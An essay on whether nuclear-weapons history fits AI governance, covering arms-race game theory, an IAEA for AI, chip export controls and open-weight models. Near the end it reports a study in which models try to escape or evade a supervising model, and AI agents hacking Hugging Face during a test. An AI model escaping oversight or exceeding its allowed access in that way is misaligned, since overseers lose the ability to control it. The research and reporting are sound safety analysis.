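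Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the majority gave way and that, by 3:30 on the Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but the news agencies' accounts match his on the result. States have until 2028 to work out an "instrument", whose rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States.

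Oppenheimer's own attempt at international control also failed. Early in 1946 he supplied many of the ideas for a US government report that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of atomic work. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. His version added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. On 30 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks gradually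 ended without agreement.

Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans would have had to give up their only advantage before they could check Soviet compliance, and the Soviets would have had to admit foreign inspectors, whom they expected to be spies, while the Americans still had the bomb. Better inspection might have helped, but not if Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. His scientists had been hard at work on one since August 1945.

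Schallenberg's hope faces a similar difficulty. Baruch tried to abolish the veto and failed, and in Geneva every state kept one, which Russia used. There is also little sign that Russia or the United States would give up autonomous weapons if the other did. Both want fewer restrictions on developing them. Autonomous weapons are useful against many opponents, and an army that has them runs little risk of destroying itself.

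### An illustrative example

Superintelligence may be different, because a country that built it could lose everything even if it won the race. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that two countries can each hold back or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one builds it, that country gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5 on average. But building it could also cause a disaster, such as losing control of the system, in which case both countries lose 100 instead, even if one held back. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if one country builds and 8 per cent if both race, because racers cut corners.

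A country that builds alone can therefore expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the other country can expect −5. If both race, each can expect 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.4.

| Country A's choice | A's expected payoff if B holds back | A's expected payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −5 |
| Race | 4.5 | −3.4 |

Country A does better to hold back if country B holds back (5 against 4.5) and to race if B races (−3.4 against −5). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Here each country would keep an agreement if it were confident that the other was keeping it, so the outcome depends on their ability to verify compliance.

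*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a government that believes the case for racing to superintelligence should prefer that nobody race. Advocates of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people who did control it could overpower the rest of their country and end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

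*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The conclusion depends on how governments judge the danger. If the lone builder's risk in the example is 4 per cent instead of 5, building alone yields 5.6, and racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. If a joint race carries a 10 per cent risk, racing yields −5.5, and a country does better to hold back even if the other races. Katzke and Futerman give their own example, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that thinks being at China's mercy is as bad as extinction would go ahead.

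The payoffs also determine how reliable verification must be. In the example, a country should hold back only if it is at least 76 per cent sure that the other is doing so. Katzke and Futerman's own table gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those values, 11 per cent is enough. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect". That is true for their figures, but it would be unwise to rely on it when small changes in the assumptions matter so much.

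They think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, but they expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from ordinary AI. So far it has not been, because the companies pursuing superintelligence sell the models they build along the way, and the same data centre can train a new system or answer customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Inspectors could probably confirm that a country had stopped building data centres, but it would be much harder to confirm what the country was doing inside its existing ones.

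### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November, and the White House compared it directly with the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze notes this comparison in an article that Caixin published in Chinese in October 2026. Its title means "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project".

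The Genesis Mission uses AI and the government's laboratories to speed up scientific research, and it could succeed without anyone building superintelligence. Only the commission proposed a race for the most powerful AI, so Katzke and Futerman's objections apply mainly to its plan.

Another objection is that rivals would interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, others would sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI powers are already in this position. An openly declared Manhattan Project for AI would be an obvious target, whereas Germany and Japan did not know where the original was and could not have reached it.

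A credible threat of sabotage removes the reward for winning the race alone, so countries may hold back even if they don't trust one another. The Allies did sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water in Norway in 1943, but they were already at war with Germany. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", though they add that either might take the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage. Relying on a threat that governments would carry out only at the last moment is dangerous, because they might misjudge when that moment had come.

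### Profit and the physicists' reasons

The arguments above treat countries as the racers. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, argues that money makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project wrong. He says the people building today's dangerous technology are not "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" and blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats Esteban Actis's point on X that the government could have stopped the Manhattan Project in 1942 without noticeably affecting the American economy, whereas stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. Tooze also thinks the nuclear comparison is too comforting, because people who make it know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

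Tooze is right that the rival is often another company. When Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, he had Google in mind as the competitor. A treaty with China would not remove investors' reasons to continue, and a government that fears a market crash will be slow to sign one. But a race for profit is easier to stop than an arms race in one respect. Each government can make rules for the companies on its own territory and send inspectors to enforce them, while no higher authority can do the same to the United States and China.

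In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept building something they knew could destroy civilisation. He found several that he also hears from AI developers. One is that the enemy will build it. Another is that discovery is inevitable. The British physicist James Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would make a bomb, began taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them 28 years later. States also want such a technology as a mark of national power. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it.

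The history only partly supports the claim of inevitability. Once physicists had the right instruments, somebody was going to discover fission. But a bomb also took an enormous industrial effort that a government had to choose to pay for, and Ord gives many examples of countries that failed to meet the scientific, engineering or political requirements. Germany had a head start but chose not to make the effort.

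Tallarita's most troubling reason is disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought this unlikely. Tallarita likewise admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing how he lives. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which might at least make them less likely to start a war over it. But a government that puts the chance of disaster near zero has no reason to hold back, even if it can verify that its rival has done so.

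## How AI differs from the bomb as a technology

Even governments that feared superintelligence would need someone to check that their rivals were holding back. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, and people who compare AI with the bomb often propose a similar agency for AI. Whether it would work depends on what the two technologies are made of as well as on good intentions.

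### An atomic energy agency for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that superintelligence would eventually need "something like an IAEA". The agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. Its inspectors could examine systems, order audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed them. Models well below the threshold would be exempt. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable, but they also wrote that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that more and more groups are trying to build it. If so, an agency that finds projects by their size would have to keep lowering its threshold, and might end up inspecting companies it was supposed to leave alone.

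An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025 whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis did not explicitly endorse the comparison, but he called for an international institution to govern AI and gave the IAEA as an example. During an inconclusive summit in Paris that February, he said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He still wanted cooperation in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling it "very hard with geopolitics as it is today". The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI.

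### How nuclear controls work

Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations run on fuel with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. A country can enrich uranium to that level, or it can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. It can generate nuclear power without doing either. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep nuclear power separate from the production of weapons material.

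Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to build one and agreed to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material against their records. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Supplier countries also refuse to sell sensitive equipment to governments they distrust.

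Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, according to Asterisk. That would have made twelve nuclear-armed countries, and today there are nine. But the treaty system failed to stop North Korea from leaving in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation but has no power to stop one.

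### One technology with thousands of uses

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that nuclear controls are a poor model for AI, partly because AI has a wider range of uses. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across the whole economy. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in international politics is the bomb. Most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many of the military ones will help people make decisions.

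This makes an inspector's job much harder. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has very few peaceful uses, but a large AI model has thousands. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists design drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and no setting on the machine separates the two uses.

OpenAI's founders proposed inspecting only AI projects above a threshold, which is meant to pick out the few most dangerous. This partly answers the objection, but computing power is a much rougher sign of danger than the level of uranium enrichment, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. One study of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles concludes that engineers should first make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Until they do, an agency could find the largest projects without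 knowing which to stop.

### Chips as a substitute for uranium

The second difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is that AI lacks an excludable input, meaning an essential material or tool that suppliers can withhold from others. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially "an export cartel on nuclear materials", and a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can obtain.

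For AI, the best candidate for government control is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates design. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control chips better than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Baker found in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than it was for some nuclear treaties, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Under a scheme called "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out.

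Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China. They expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually, and point out that better algorithms let a company do more with the chips it already has.

Smuggling is the weakest of these objections. A few kilograms of missing plutonium can make a bomb, so nuclear controls have to be nearly perfect. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so a few smuggled crates make little difference. Chip controls can therefore miss a lot of smuggling and still slow a rival down. They are also more promising than controls on the finished model. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that restrictions on exporting software and data have historically worked far worse than those on physical goods.

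The time gained is short, however. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest private models by some months. By comparison, the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, took four years to match the Trinity test. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022, and nobody knows how large the gap between the models would have been without those restrictions.

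Delaying the spread of an AI ability by some months is useful if there is a plan for using the time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that preventing the spread of dangerous AI abilities is unrealistic. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends instead using "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. During a buffer, hospitals could patch their software, and laboratories that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point about export controls, which they think give governments time that they then have to use.

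### Releasing a model to the public

Chip controls have a further weakness with no real nuclear counterpart. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, accept that a developer could undermine the controls by releasing a model's weights. The nearest nuclear case is probably Joliot-Curie's 1939 paper on neutrons, whose publication Szilard tried to stop. Readers of that paper still had to find uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product.

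Klyman and Piliero add that a little extra training can easily and cheaply remove the safeguards in a published model. No inspector can recall the copies. Hassabis made the same point to TIME in April 2025, saying that once a model is open source, "the whole world can use it for anything" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*).

His solution is to keep the weights of the most powerful models private, so that a company can withdraw a model if it discovers a danger after release. Google follows this policy, but DeepSeek and Meta did not at the time, according to Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but someone who downloaded the model might be able to teach it that material later.

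Public release of AI models is a stronger objection to an IAEA for AI than smuggling. The agency would have to reach every capable developer in every country before any of them published a model, because a single release would be enough to defeat its controls.

Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what governments do with AI than who has it. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships but agreed on how close they would sail to each other. The agreement also required each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notices for AI accidents or the start of large training runs. Such promises are easier to make than promises to disarm, but they do little about a terrorist with a downloaded model because they bind only the governments that sign them.

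### Strategic value by degrees

A country either has the bomb or does not, and even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. Horowitz and Kahn cite June 2025, when long-standing fears of an Iranian bomb led Israel and the United States to strike Iran's nuclear sites. AI is more like the combustion engine because its military value rises gradually with its performance. An agency would have no obvious moment to sound the alarm, and a country with the second-best AI would still get many of the benefits.

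The same point weakens the case for racing, because a country that loses only a little by coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI have to assume that AI's value will jump at some point. Many people who want an IAEA for AI have to assume this too.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might produce such a jump by giving its maker a lasting lead, but they call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". Here they disagree with OpenAI's founders, who proposed an agency that would regulate only superintelligence. The two sides largely agree about today's models, which the founders also wanted to exclude from the agency's oversight.

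### Calculating the chance of disaster

The bomb's builders also had the advantage of a theory of how their device could destroy the world. They wondered whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a fire that spread around the planet. Just before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether such a fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* adds that Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible.

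Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained in a 1946 Los Alamos report that a fire of this kind can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Even with extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest, about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures far higher than the bombs then under consideration could produce. They still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

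Their result was a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. A probability could only have expressed doubt about the calculation itself. This may be why the figures that people attribute to Arthur Compton disagree. In Pearl Buck's account, he would accept a chance of at most three in a million. According to dev.ua's summary of a *Guardian* article, he calculated a chance of slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats the Compton story as apocryphal.

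The bomb's builders made mistakes even though they were working with known physics. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing, but they could find and correct the mistake afterwards.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants AI companies to attempt a similar calculation before they release extremely powerful systems. The result, which he calls the "Compton constant", would be the probability that such a system escapes human control. He estimated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

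The paper shows what such a calculation might look like. Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which one side, called the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, called Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then used the ratings to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The chain fails if any link fails, so three links that each hold 80 per cent of the time will all hold only 51 per cent of the time.

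| Game | The Guard's task | Chance that supervision succeeds when the final AI is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Calculating a real Compton constant from this would require knowing which game most resembles supervising a superintelligence, because the chance of failure is about even in Debate and more than nine in ten in Wargames. It would also require assuming that the trends continue well beyond any existing model, and that a model that passes one check can be trusted to carry out the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that "roleplaying at escape is significantly different from actually escaping". They compare their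 aim with American safety limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but engineers can check those limits against long records of flights and worn-out pumps.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that this case had all three. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports the panel's call for better safeguards. The case shows that the three conditions can occur together, but not how likely that is with a much more capable system. Hassabis told TIME in 2025 that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk.

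A company that published its own Compton constant would do some good, because outsiders could attack its assumptions, but the number itself would deserve little trust. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists have to estimate its severity by modelling a long chain of events, which is a closer parallel to estimating the risk from AI.

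### What scholars use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that critics who list such differences miss much of what the comparison is for. For Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, she searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI, and followed up the references. She selected 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address:

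- how societies first tried to govern a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

She found that these authors often look to nuclear history for concepts, such as deterrence, or for warnings, rather than for a design to copy. One group combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Among the warnings, the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. And because serious people once proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, scholars find it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

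The comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a difference can itself be a warning. Someone who studies how inspectors count plutonium, for example, may realise that nobody can count copies of a model. But this doesn't justify an IAEA for AI. Most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress the limits of using the IAEA as a template, and many recommend combining parts of several institutions instead. The lessons for safety regulation within a country seem to transfer best. One is that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that their risks are below a set limit before going ahead. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also treats governing AI at home as more urgent than building international frameworks.

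Hatz's method favours her conclusion somewhat. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth, so her review was unlikely to include writers who simply rejected the comparison. It also concerns scholars, who have time to work out where a comparison fails, whereas Horowitz and Kahn worry that governments may spend years on an "IAEA for AI" and neglect the standards bodies that could do more. Gibbons similarly complains that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The history that makes ambitious plans for international control of AI thinkable also does so for a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States government has so far shown more interest.
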